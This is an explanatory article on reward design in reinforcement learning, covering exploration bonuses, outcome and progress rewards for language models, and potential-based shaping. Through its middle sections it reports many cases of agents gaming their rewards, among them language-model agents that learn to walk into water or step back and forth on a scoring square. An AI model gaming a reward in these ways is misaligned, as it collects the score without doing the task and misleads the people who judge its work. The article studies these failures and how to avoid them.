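On a map of four rooms, where the goal and the starting point changed from episode to episode, nearly every agent with a bonus earned less than the baseline. The agents with bonuses also covered no more of the map than the baseline did. Agents with the curiosity or entropy bonus lingered in and around the room where they started. On another map, where the task was to open a red door and then a blue one, the agent with the entropy bonus learned to go to the red door and ignore the blue one.

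Villalobos-Arias and colleagues also measured how much each trained agent differed from the baseline in how much time it spent on each square, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). Without the correction, the differences ranged from 0.27 to 0.99. On an empty map, some of the agents that differed most took better routes than the baseline, so a large difference was not always a bad sign. The comparison includes no figure for two baseline agents, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. The size of the bonus also mattered a great deal. The researchers tuned it by hand for each map and method, choosing weights from 1 down to 0.000001.

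In an earlier experiment by Burda and colleagues, described by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, agents in a larger game stood next to hazards because encounters with them were rare and so earned a bonus. The experimenters called this "dancing with skulls". An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict can also get stuck watching a screen of random static, which never becomes predictable. A bonus based on visit counts, by contrast, shrinks to a tenth of its original size after 100 visits.

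### When a language model almost never succeeds

A language model's earlier training already makes some correct answers fairly likely, and reinforcement learning builds on those rather than starting from random behaviour. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how the starting probability of a correct answer interacts with the type of reward. They used one problem from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition: how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? The answer is 117.

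The outcome reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For the progress reward, a larger language model acted as a process reward model and checked each solution for five milestones, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. The correct answer still earned 1. The weights increased because a model might complete a few steps and stop if every step were worth the same. A penalty discouraged the model from repeating early steps to collect partial credit.

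Clay and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters from three starting points and then sampled 128 answers from each result:

| Starting point | Correct before training | After outcome reward | After progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Model first taught the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Model first taught to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

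The unmodified model succeeded only with the progress reward. However, the experiment used a single problem for both training and testing, and the researchers knew the solution when they wrote the milestones. The experiment therefore shows what an accurate progress reward can achieve, but not whether a designer could write one for a problem that nobody has solved.

The model in the bottom row never gave the correct answer, but its average reward under the progress reward climbed to about 0.6. The five milestones add up to exactly 0.6, the most that any wrong answer could earn. Clay and colleagues interpret the climb as partial relearning, which is plausible. But a designer who watched only the reward would have seen steady improvement and not known that the model was still getting every answer wrong.

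The middle row shows that once the model had learned from a demonstration (a worked solution), the outcome reward did as well as the progress reward. Demonstrations also helped in a second task, where models had to recite a film quotation exactly. One model never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and neither an outcome reward nor a reward for coming closer to the right wording changed that. Its attempts were probably all about equally far from the quotation. After training on the quotation, the model produced it 42.8% of the time, and reinforcement learning with either reward raised this to 100%.

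Demonstrations require somebody who can already do the task, and they bias the agent towards that person's method. On the AIME problem, the unmodified model found valid solutions that differed from the worked solution. The amount of help also matters. *Agent-G²* (2026), which trains agents with hints, points out that few attempts succeed with too little guidance, while nearly all succeed with too much, so the algorithm again has nothing to compare.

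Easier tasks are another way to get a first success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a language model on a graph search problem that it never solved at the start. Methods with dense rewards, incentives for diversity and better credit assignment all failed. Adding easier examples to the training set worked, with no change to the algorithm. This may be because learning a task in parts takes fewer attempts. An agent that can master the 30 choices as three separate tasks of ten, one after another, needs about 3 × 1,024 attempts instead of 1.07 billion. This works only if the designer can divide the task and the agent keeps what it learned from the easier parts.

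### More attempts instead of more rewards

There are good reasons to keep the outcome reward if the agent can be trained with it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that outcome rewards are simple to specify and harder to hack, whereas each added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. Outcome rewards also leave the agent free to find its own method, as AlphaGo did with move 37.

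Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome rewards are enough for long tasks and that earlier training runs stalled because the agents made too few attempts. Their argument concerns a common training method that runs a group of n attempts at the same task and gives attempt i the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

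The algorithm makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every score is zero and the task teaches nothing. For a model that solves the task with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, this is 34% for eight attempts and 81% for 32.

Pu and colleagues tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate everyday applications over dozens of turns. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks for 90 steps, with 32 attempts per task at each step, and rewarded an attempt only if it passed every final test. The trained model completed 79.5% of the standard test tasks. With longer episodes, it completed 83.2%, compared with 32.4% for the untrained model. Reducing the attempts per task to eight lowered the 79.5% score by 16.4 points.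 Replacing the outcome reward with the fraction of tests passed lowered it by only 1.8 points, a gap that Pu and colleagues call suggestive because they trained each variant once.

The variant with groups of eight attempts also had only a quarter as many attempts in total, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of group size from that of the amount of practice. Pu and colleagues say the most important remaining check is a comparison with equal computing. The approach also takes a lot of computing, with 2,880 attempts per training task in the main run, and it needs a reliable verdict on each attempt. Silent faults in the environment held similar runs at about 47% until the researchers stabilised their servers.

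Other experiments favour progress rewards. In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) generate long computing tasks by building a correct final state and then corrupting the files that the agent receives. A program can then compare the agent's work with the correct state after every turn and compute a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. An attempt earns 0.25 × Φ, plus 1 if it passes the final check. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters, using 24 attempts per task. The outcome reward alone left the model's average graded score at 0.25, while the full reward raised it to 0.29 and needed about half the computing per step. The share of tasks solved at least once in five tries rose from 0.06 to 0.11, but this is a gain of only one task, because each task counts for about one eighteenth of the total.

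*ProCredit* (2026) reports a similar advantage on AppWorld itself. Its method reruns the final acceptance checks after every turn and rewards the change in their results. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this beat the best outcome-reward method by 4.1 percentage points. The result conflicts less with Pu and colleagues' than it seems to, because their alternative reward gave partial credit only once, at the end, and so could not show which turn had helped.

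The grouping method can also give a progress reward far more influence than the designer intended. In a group where every attempt fails, the rewards differ only in their progress term, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight on that term. Weights of 0.25 and 0.025 then produce nearly the same scores. This is useful if the measure of progress is sound, because it ranks the failures. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a poorer measure, a reward for correctly predicting the next observation. Training collapsed at every weight tested across a tenfold range. Removing the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level of agents without the extra reward.

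### When each choice is reasonable

An outcome reward alone is a reasonable first choice when success can be checked reliably and the agent already succeeds sometimes. To have an 80% chance of at least one success in a group of attempts, the agent needs about 32 attempts if it succeeds 5% of the time, 160 at 1% and 1,600 at 0.1%. The random agent facing 30 choices would need about 1.7 billion. A designer can estimate the success rate with a small trial before training and decide whether it is feasible to run enough attempts.

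A progress reward can make sense where the designer can check intermediate states almost as reliably as the result. Hu and colleagues require their progress score to be zero for untouched files and for 14 deliberate attempts to game it, to reach 1 only when the final check would pass, and to fall when the agent destroys finished work. They also keep the progress reward small enough that a failed attempt never receives more reward than a successful one. Distance to the goal in the mountain car problem would not meet these requirements, because it falls and rises again along every successful route.

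Demonstrations and easier tasks suit an agent that never succeeds, because its failed attempts may not differ in any way that partial credit could usefully reward. Demonstrations are the natural choice when people can do the task and the designer does not mind the agent imitating them. Easier tasks need no expert, but they must exercise the skills that the hard task requires. An exploration bonus is most useful when the designer knows neither how to reach the goal nor a good sign of progress, and the environment is small enough that the agent will eventually run out of new things to find. Even then, the designer should reduce the bonus as training goes on and check the agent's behaviour as well as its score.

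## How agents exploit rewards for progress

Hu and colleagues designed their progress score to fall whenever the agent destroyed finished work. Many designers have rewarded progress without such a safeguard, and their agents found ways to collect the rewards without getting closer to the goal. The best-known cases involve a simulated bicycle, a toy robot, a robot arm and some video games. Simple arithmetic largely explains each of them.

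### Free retreat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. An untrained agent falls over long before it gets near the goal, so a reward for arriving would have taught it very little. They therefore rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal. In their first experiments they did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever it headed towards the goal.

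Suppose, to simplify, that the goal is 1,000 metres away, and that the agent earns 1 point for each metre it rides towards the goal and loses nothing for each metre it rides back. A lap that takes the bicycle 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earns 10 points and leaves the bicycle where it started. A hundred laps earn 1,000 points, as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the agent can keep circling to earn more. If the agent lost 1 point for each metre back, the lap would earn nothing.

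This explains why circling earned reward, but not why the agent preferred it to riding straight. Riding straight earns a reward of 1 for every metre, while going back and forth earns it for only half of them. With a discount factor of 0.99 per metre, the total discounted reward is about 100 for riding straight and about 52 for going back and forth. Going back and forth is better only when the discount factor exceeds about 0.9993, because the agent then gives nearly full weight to rewards from laps it rides after the point when it could have reached the goal.

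The bicycle may have circled because circling was easier than riding straight. Randløv and Alstrøm point out that circles of a certain radius are physically very stable on a bicycle. An agent that can't yet ride straight can still ride in a circle, and their reward function gave it some reward for doing so. About twenty years later, Le and Chung used newer learning algorithms to train a single agent to balance and steer to the target without shaping.

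A designer may also fail to penalise moving backwards because it seems impossible. Vamplew (2004), in *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning*, ran a standard learning algorithm on a small Lego robot. One task was to follow a marked path, and the reward encouraged the robot to stay on it. The robot could only go forward, left or right, so the obvious way to stay on the path was to follow it around the bends. But the robot could also zigzag slowly backwards by alternating two combinations of these moves. It learned to drive along the straight first stretch, back up, and repeat.

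The natural fix would have been to base the reward on how far along the path the robot was. The robot's sensors were too limited for that, so Vamplew added a reward for the action of moving forward. This fix is weaker because it rewards the robot's actions rather than its position. To penalize moving back along the path, a designer needs a way to detect it, which is easy in a simulator but may be hard on a real robot.

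### Payments that the agent can collect again

In the boat racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, but none directly for finishing the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which researchers had assumed would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

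The game's makers laid out the targets for human players, who mostly want to finish the race and treat the points as an extra. The agent had no reason to go round the course except to score points. OpenAI suggests that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's driving might have prevented the circling. This is plausible, because anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing, even though its score was high.

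Whether a loop like this beats finishing depends on the discount factor. Suppose a checkpoint pays 1 every 4 steps for as long as the agent keeps circling, while a finish line 10 steps away pays 10 and ends the episode. Start counting just after the agent has collected a payment, so that the next one is 4 steps away. Looping for ever is worth

γ⁴ + γ⁸ + γ¹² + … = γ⁴ ÷ (1 − γ⁴),

and going straight to the finish is worth 10 × γ¹⁰.

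| Discount factor γ | Value of looping | Value of finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Loop |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 24.4 | 9.0 | Loop |
| 0.999 | 249 | 9.9 | Loop |

The agent finishes when the discount factor γ is 0.9 but loops when it is 0.99, because a higher γ gives more weight to later rewards and the loop supplies them endlessly. An agent with a very low γ also loops, because it gives little weight to a prize 10 steps away. In this example, finishing yields the higher return only when γ is between about 0.72 and 0.97. A designer who raises γ so that the agent gives more weight to a distant goal can therefore stop it from reaching that goal.

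A larger reward for finishing helps only to a limited extent. At γ = 0.99, it has to be about 27 to outweigh the rewards from looping, and at γ = 0.999 it has to be about 252. The required reward keeps growing as γ approaches 1, because the agent can collect it only once.

A time limit caps the reward the agent can earn by looping, but it can lead to other odd behaviour. With γ = 1 and a limit of 100 steps, the agent earns 10 by going straight to the finish and 25 by looping until time runs out. It earns the most, 32, by looping for 88 steps and then heading for the finish, where it arrives with two steps to spare. An agent that can't observe how much time is left can't do this reliably, so it may keep looping.

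Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used no discount factor. They trained agents for Atari games with an evolution strategy, which creates many slightly altered copies of a neural network, has each one play the game, and combines the best scorers into the next network. They used 798 copies in each round and combined the 50 with the highest total scores over as many as 25,000 steps. Play continued after the agent lost a life. A small gain that the agent could repeat thousands of times therefore counted in full each time.

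One of the games was Q\*bert, in which the player hops between platforms to complete a level. An agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was next to it and jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so the agent kept repeating the cycle. An agent playing another game, Alien, picked up an item that made it invincible and then went to the place where enemies appear to collect the reward for each new arrival, but it could not tell when the invincibility ran out.

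Another Q\*bert agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before time ran out. The agent could not always trigger this bug, and the same network got a low score in 22 of 30 test games. In one training run, the final network averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, which fits a few very high scores among many ordinary ones. The other two runs with the same settings averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

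### Signs of progress without the progress

An agent can also earn a progress reward by producing the measured result in an unintended way. The best-known example is the flipped Lego block. The original report differs from the usual account and attributes the fault to a reward for progress.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. It had 150 steps to do this, or 7.5 seconds of simulated time. With a reward only for the finished stack, the agents made no progress, so the researchers added rewards for the stages on the way:

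| Stage | What the program checks | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The point where the fingertips would meet is inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The first brick is stacked on the second | 1 |

The agent receives these rewards at every step that it spends in the state described, and not just once per stage.

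The program checks for a grasp using only the height of the brick. Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. The measured height also depends on which point of the brick the program uses. While they were still designing the reward, the program used the wrong point, and the agent flipped the brick to collect the grasping reward. If the point is on the underside, for example, turning the brick upside down raises that point by the brick's full height without a grasp.

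Krakovna and colleagues describe the reward differently, as the height of the block's bottom face when the arm is not touching the block. That would be a faulty test of a finished stack, since an arm that isn't touching the block can't be grasping it. The original paper, which is probably the better guide to what the researchers rewarded, attributes the flip to the grasping reward and does not say which reference point was wrong.

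The same paper mentions an agent that did grasp the brick, but in a way that made stacking impossible. The measurement was correct, but the rewards for reaching and grasping did not depend on how the arm held the brick, although the next stage did. A progress reward can therefore measure one stage accurately and still lead the agent to a state from which it cannot complete the next.

Each reward needs its own measurement, which can be wrong, but Popov and colleagues would have found it hard to avoid these problems by using fewer rewards. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the agents learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching made them learn to grasp much faster, but they still didn't learn to stack. They learned the whole task only with further rewards that rose smoothly as the hand neared the brick and as the held brick neared its destination.

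The task also became easier when every episode began at a random point along a successful run, because some episodes then started with the arm close to finishing the stack. The reward for the finished stack was then enough by itself, and all the agents learned the task within a million steps. This method avoids the need to define partial success, but a demonstrator or an already trained agent has to produce the successful runs.

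### Losing income by moving on

Popov and colleagues also trained an agent that held the brick but did not stack it. Stacking the brick required letting go of it, which would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

In the final version of the reward, an agent holding the brick right above its destination earns nearly 0.5 per step, and one that has stacked it earns 1 per step. If there is plenty of time left and an agent that drops the brick earns nothing more, letting go earns more on average only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. A beginner succeeds less often than that, so it earns more by holding on than by practising the step it most needs to learn. A skilled agent would earn more by stacking, so the reward can hinder learning even though it is highest for the finished task.

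Something similar happens in Road Runner, an Atari game in which the player runs away from a coyote and earns points for eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment in level 1, which makes them repeat part of the level. They earn more points there than they would on level 2, which takes a long time to master and where they score badly at first.

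Suppose replaying the end of level 1 earns 20 points, while a beginner earns 5 on level 2 and an expert earns 100. A beginner that moves on to level 2 earns 15 points less each time, and it has to keep earning less until it has improved a great deal. Saunders and colleagues call the replaying a local optimum, meaning that small changes make the result worse even though a very different way of playing would be better. They add that a human player would never get stuck in it.

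The discount factor may make this worse. It was 0.99 for Road Runner, which gives a reward 500 steps away a weight of only 0.7%. Losing a life lowers the agent's score if the game ends sooner as a result, but if that end is hundreds of steps away, the loss will barely affect the agent's choices. The benefit of replaying the level comes much sooner. In the checkpoint example, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 led the agent to loop, but here a higher γ might make the agent less likely to die on purpose.

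### Ending the episode to escape penalties

Designers often subtract a small amount from the reward at every step so that the agent will hurry. The agent may then get more total reward by failing quickly than by succeeding slowly. Suppose the household robot loses 1 point per step. Reaching the door, 30 steps away, gives it 10 points, and falling down a staircase 3 steps away ends the episode. Going to the door earns a total of 10 − 30 = −20 and falling down the stairs earns −3, so the best policy under this reward is to fall. The designer could fix this by making the door worth more than 27 points or by adding a penalty of more than 17 points for falling.

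Even a reward that passes this test can teach a beginner to fail. If the door pays 50, a robot that knows the way earns 50 − 30 = 20, which is much better than falling. But a robot that gets lost may wander until a time limit of 100 steps and earn −100. If it finds the door with probability p, its expected return from trying is

20p − 100(1 − p),

which is higher than −3 only when p is above about 81%. Until the robot is that reliable, it does better by heading for the stairs, and then it never learns the way to the door.

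In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) observed this kind of failure in Island Navigation, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping into the water. The agent loses 1 point per step, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or enters the water. They trained language models to choose moves from a text version of the grid. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. They seem to have misidentified the water as the goal, and training reinforced the mistake because an agent that entered the water early received fewer penalties than one that wandered.

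Çağatan and Zhao used the grouping method that Pu and colleagues analysed, with four attempts in each group. An attempt could therefore get a positive score just by being less bad than the rest. Suppose three attempts wander and each receive a reward of −50, while the fourth drowns after five steps and receives −5. The drowning attempt gets a score of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so the algorithm makes drowning more likely.

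Reaching the goal was a better policy than drowning under this reward. It earned about 45, and much larger models scored between 43 and 46 without any training on the task. A 14-billion-parameter model also learned to reach the goal in one training run, but the result was not stable across runs. The smaller models failed because they almost never reached the goal during training, so drowning was the best outcome they had to learn from.

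### How often agents do this

These cases became well known because they are striking, which limits what can be concluded from them. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and from contributions by other researchers. One well-documented example is enough to show that a failure is possible, and it can also show how the failure works if the researchers published the reward. The bicycle example, for instance, shows that an agent can gain reward by exploiting the lack of a penalty for moving away from the goal.

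But 60 examples can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody collected the projects in which a similar reward caused no trouble. They also can't show which fault is most common, because people are more likely to report a burning boat that outscores human players than a robot that takes a slightly wasteful route to collect an extra point. The list may therefore omit many dull failures and make dramatic ones seem more typical than they are.

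Knox, Allievi and colleagues, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, developed eight simple checks for reward functions and applied them to published work on self-driving cars. They found flaws in nearly all of the reward functions. Because they started with published rewards rather than reported accidents, their result depends much less on what people find striking and gives a better idea of how common such flaws are. It doesn't show how often agents exploit these flaws, since an agent may never learn to do so.

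*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a miniature boat race designed to measure how often agents exploit a known flaw in their reward. The track is a ring of eight squares, four of which have an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 point for every step. It can drive around the track as intended, or keep stepping on and off the same arrow square.

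The two behaviours earn the same reward. A boat going around the track alternates between arrow squares and plain ones, so it earns +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. A boat stepping on and off one arrow square earns the same sequence, so the two returns are equal under any discount factor. Without discounting, 50 steps of either earn 25. The CoastRunners agent scored more by circling in the lagoon than it could have by racing, but here the reward doesn't favour either behaviour.

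Whether an agent learns to drive around the track or to step back and forth therefore depends on the agent and its training. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), ten small networks trained on this boat race with γ = 0.9 all learned to drive around the track. Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a text version, and models of every size learned to step back and forth on one square. The trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter models earned a reward of about 22 but scored close to 0 on a hidden measure of progress around the track, where the maximum is about 50.

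Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, because the models found the back-and-forth movement immediately and never tried a full lap. Adding a small entropy bonus to encourage exploration changed nothing, and a bonus ten times larger made the models' output incoherent. But more exploration might not have been enough, since a model that tried a lap would have earned no more for it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that they tested without further training, did drive around the track. It scored 48 on the hidden measure and earned a reward of 24, barely more than the models that stepped back and forth.

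GPT-5-mini, an untrained model that they also count as reward hacking, is better described as playing badly. They classify it this way because it began moving back and forth between two squares late in an episode, but its average reward was only about 9, so it was doing poorly even by the measure it was supposedly exploiting.

In these experiments, the same flawed reward led to the exploit in none of ten runs with one kind of learner, but at every model size with another. A failure rate measured on one kind of agent is a poor guide to another's behaviour, even with the same reward.

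## Rewarding progress without changing the best behaviour

The bicycle agent rode in circles because its reward function rewarded movement towards the goal but did not penalise movement away from it. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a general remedy, potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a score, called its potential, and at each step the agent receives the change in that score as a reward. Moving away then loses as much reward as moving closer gained, so these rewards add up to zero over any path that returns to its starting state.

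### Paying for the change in a score

Write Φ(s) for the potential of state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the task. For the bicycle, a natural potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. With γ = 1, each metre closer then pays 1 and each metre back costs 1. The lap of 10 metres towards the goal and 10 metres back earned 10 points under the one-sided reward. Now it earns 10 − 10 = 0, and so do a hundred laps.

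The same change would have helped with the robot arm that held on to its brick to keep earning the grasping reward. If the designer rewards a change of state, the arm receives the reward once for lifting the brick and nothing more for holding it.

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell is that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies exactly as it was. To see why, add up the discounted payments along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_N:

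[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Every state in the middle of the path cancels, which leaves only the two ends:

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose its starting state, so −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. In an endless episode with γ below 1, the other term approaches 0 as N grows if the potential is bounded. In an episode that ends, the term is 0 if the designer sets the final potential to 0. In both cases, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot change how the policies rank.

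Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, points out that the shift is the same for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one. The argument also holds when Φ is poorly chosen. If a designer got the sign wrong and scored states by their distance from the goal, learning would be harder, but the best policy would still be to go to the goal.

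Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that the form is, in one sense, necessary. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the result, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward on transitions that preserves the optimal policies for every environment and every original reward, apart from harmless changes such as doubling every reward. Other additions can be safe in a particular case. For example, no potential produces a penalty of 1 for bumping into a wall, but the designer of the room-crossing robot could safely add one in a room where the shortest route never touches a wall. The same penalty could do harm in a house where the quickest way through is to push open a swing door. A designer who knows the environment well enough to rule out such cases can use other forms.

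### Why standing still can earn a reward

With a discount factor below 1, single payments can look wrong. Take γ = 0.99 and an agent that stands still 20 metres from the goal. Its potential is −20 before the step and −20 after it, so it receives

0.99 × (−20) − (−20) = 0.2

for doing nothing, and it receives this again at every step. That looks like the bicycle's fault all over again. But the payments are worth less and less as the episode goes on, and an endless series of them comes to 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 20. This is the same total as for any other path from that starting point, because −Φ(s₀) is 20. Suppose the agent covers 1 metre per step:

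| Behaviour, starting 20 m from the goal | First step | First 20 steps | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0.20 | 3.6 | 20 |
| Go 10 m closer and 10 m back, for ever | 1.19 | 3.6 | 20 |
| Walk straight to the goal | 1.19 | 20 | 20 |
| Walk 20 m away and stay there | −0.79 | −12.7 | 20 |

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. This is literally true when γ = 1. When γ = 0.99, the lap in the table earns 3.6, but standing still for the same 20 steps earns just as much. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore uses the weaker statement that no policy can raise its total by looping.

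The differences in the middle columns can still mislead a learner. Suppose a wall blocks the direct path to the goal, and the only route there starts with 20 metres in the opposite direction. If the learner's episodes end after 20 steps, or its algorithm looks no further ahead than that, it gets 3.6 for standing still and −12.7 for starting on the right route.

The fault grows with distance from the goal. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that when potentials are negative and vary continuously, a small enough step away from the goal always earns a positive shaping reward. The step must be less than about 20 centimetres at 20 metres from the goal, and less than about 10 metres at the bicycle's 1,000 metres. At 1,000 metres, a 1-metre step away from the goal therefore earns 9.0 and a 1-metre step towards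 it earns 11.0. The better direction still earns more, but an agent has to try both to find that out. With positive potentials, small steps towards the goal earn a negative reward instead.

### How the episode ends

The cancellation leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which depends on where the agent finishes. Because the agent can control where it finishes, a potential that is not 0 at the end can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. With γ = 0.9, these are 900 and 109, so the agent learns to prefer the final state with no reward. The same happens for any γ above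 about 0.1.

Grześ had earlier suggested cancelling the shaping reward on the last step. That isn't enough, because a misleading difference in potential can occur one step before the end. The potential of the final state has to be 0, so that the last step subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

The rule also covers episodes that stop because time has run out. The state the agent is in when time runs out counts as final, even though the same state keeps its ordinary potential in episodes that continue past it. If the designer applies the rule to episodes of 20 steps, every entry in the table's "First 20 steps" column becomes 20. The agent that walked away loses 19 points before the last step, then receives 39 when its potential jumps from −39 to 0.

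Such a refund keeps the totals right, but a learner can mistake it for a reward for ending the episode. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses this in a grid where stepping into lava ends the episode. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward gives a shaping reward of about 0.12, while a step into the lava gives 0.5 because the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. Over the whole episode, dying and reaching the goal give the same shaping total, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them. But an agent that has never reached the goal has not yet received that reward, and at the halfway point it gets about four times as much for stepping into the lava as for the best step forward.

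### A first guess that experience corrects

Wiewiora's result explains why the totals can be right while learning goes wrong. Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. With shaping, the gap that it tries to close is

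r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Now take a second learner that receives no shaping but starts with every Q-value higher by Φ(s). Its gap is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

which is the same expression in a different order. Given the same experience, the two learners therefore make identical updates. They also choose actions in the same way, because the usual rules for choosing depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, and Φ(s) raises all of those equally.

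So a potential is a first guess at how much each state is worth, which the agent gradually corrects through experience. Whether it helps depends on how the guess compares with the task's own rewards. Suppose the task gives the agent 20 metres away a reward of 10 at the goal and nothing on the way. The best policy from there is worth about 8.3, but the guess is −20. Stepping closer turns out better than the guess, but so does standing still, which earns +0.2 from the potential. If a learner that always picks its highest estimate tries standing still first, it will keep doing so until it makes a random move that turns out better.

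If the agent loses 1 point per step instead, the best policy is worth about −18, close to the guess. Standing still gives −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, a step away gives −1.79 and a step closer gives +0.19, so only the step closer looks better than expected. Both rewards make the same shortest route optimal, but the potential is a good guide only when the agent loses a point per step.

Sutton's mountain car learner benefited from first guesses that were too high. Wiewiora warns that if the first guesses are below the true values, the time a learner needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The time grows much more slowly when the guesses are too high, at least in environments without randomness.

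Müller and Kudenko measured how much an agent's starting Q-values matter. On a 25 by 25 grid, they used the best possible potential, the true value of each state. An agent whose Q-values started at 0 learned the route quickly, but agents that started at −1 or +1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps.

The proposed remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. In the example above, adding 20 lowers the reward for every ordinary step by 20 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.2, so standing still at 20 metres now earns nothing. But the final potential has to stay at 0, so the reward for the last step into the goal falls from 1 to −19. The totals still balance, but the misleading reward now comes at the end of the episode.

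In the experiments, this mattered more for some tasks than for others. With a reward only at the goal, the agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched their starting values. With a reward of −1 per step, the matching constant was large and negative, so any ending, including running out of time, gave a reward of roughly 20. In some runs, the agent then kept returning to a square where time had once run out. Agents in that setting either learned very quickly or did not learn at all. The problem did not recur in mountain car, where the learner was a neural network and the potential was the car's speed. The agents solved that task reliably with two of the constants tested, 0 and 1, and did best with 1.

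### What a good potential has to know

Even the speed potential for mountain car is sometimes wrong, because the car has to slow down each time it changes direction. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the true value of each state, which would make learning easy. An agent with that potential would need to look only one step ahead. However, a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task.

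Ng, Harada and Russell used approximations. In a grid where each move succeeded 80% of the time, their potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. In another grid the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal would have drawn it past the flags, so they used

Φ = −t × (4.5 − n) ÷ 5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. To write this down, a designer has to know that the order matters and roughly how far off the goal is, and the state has to record which flags the agent already holds.

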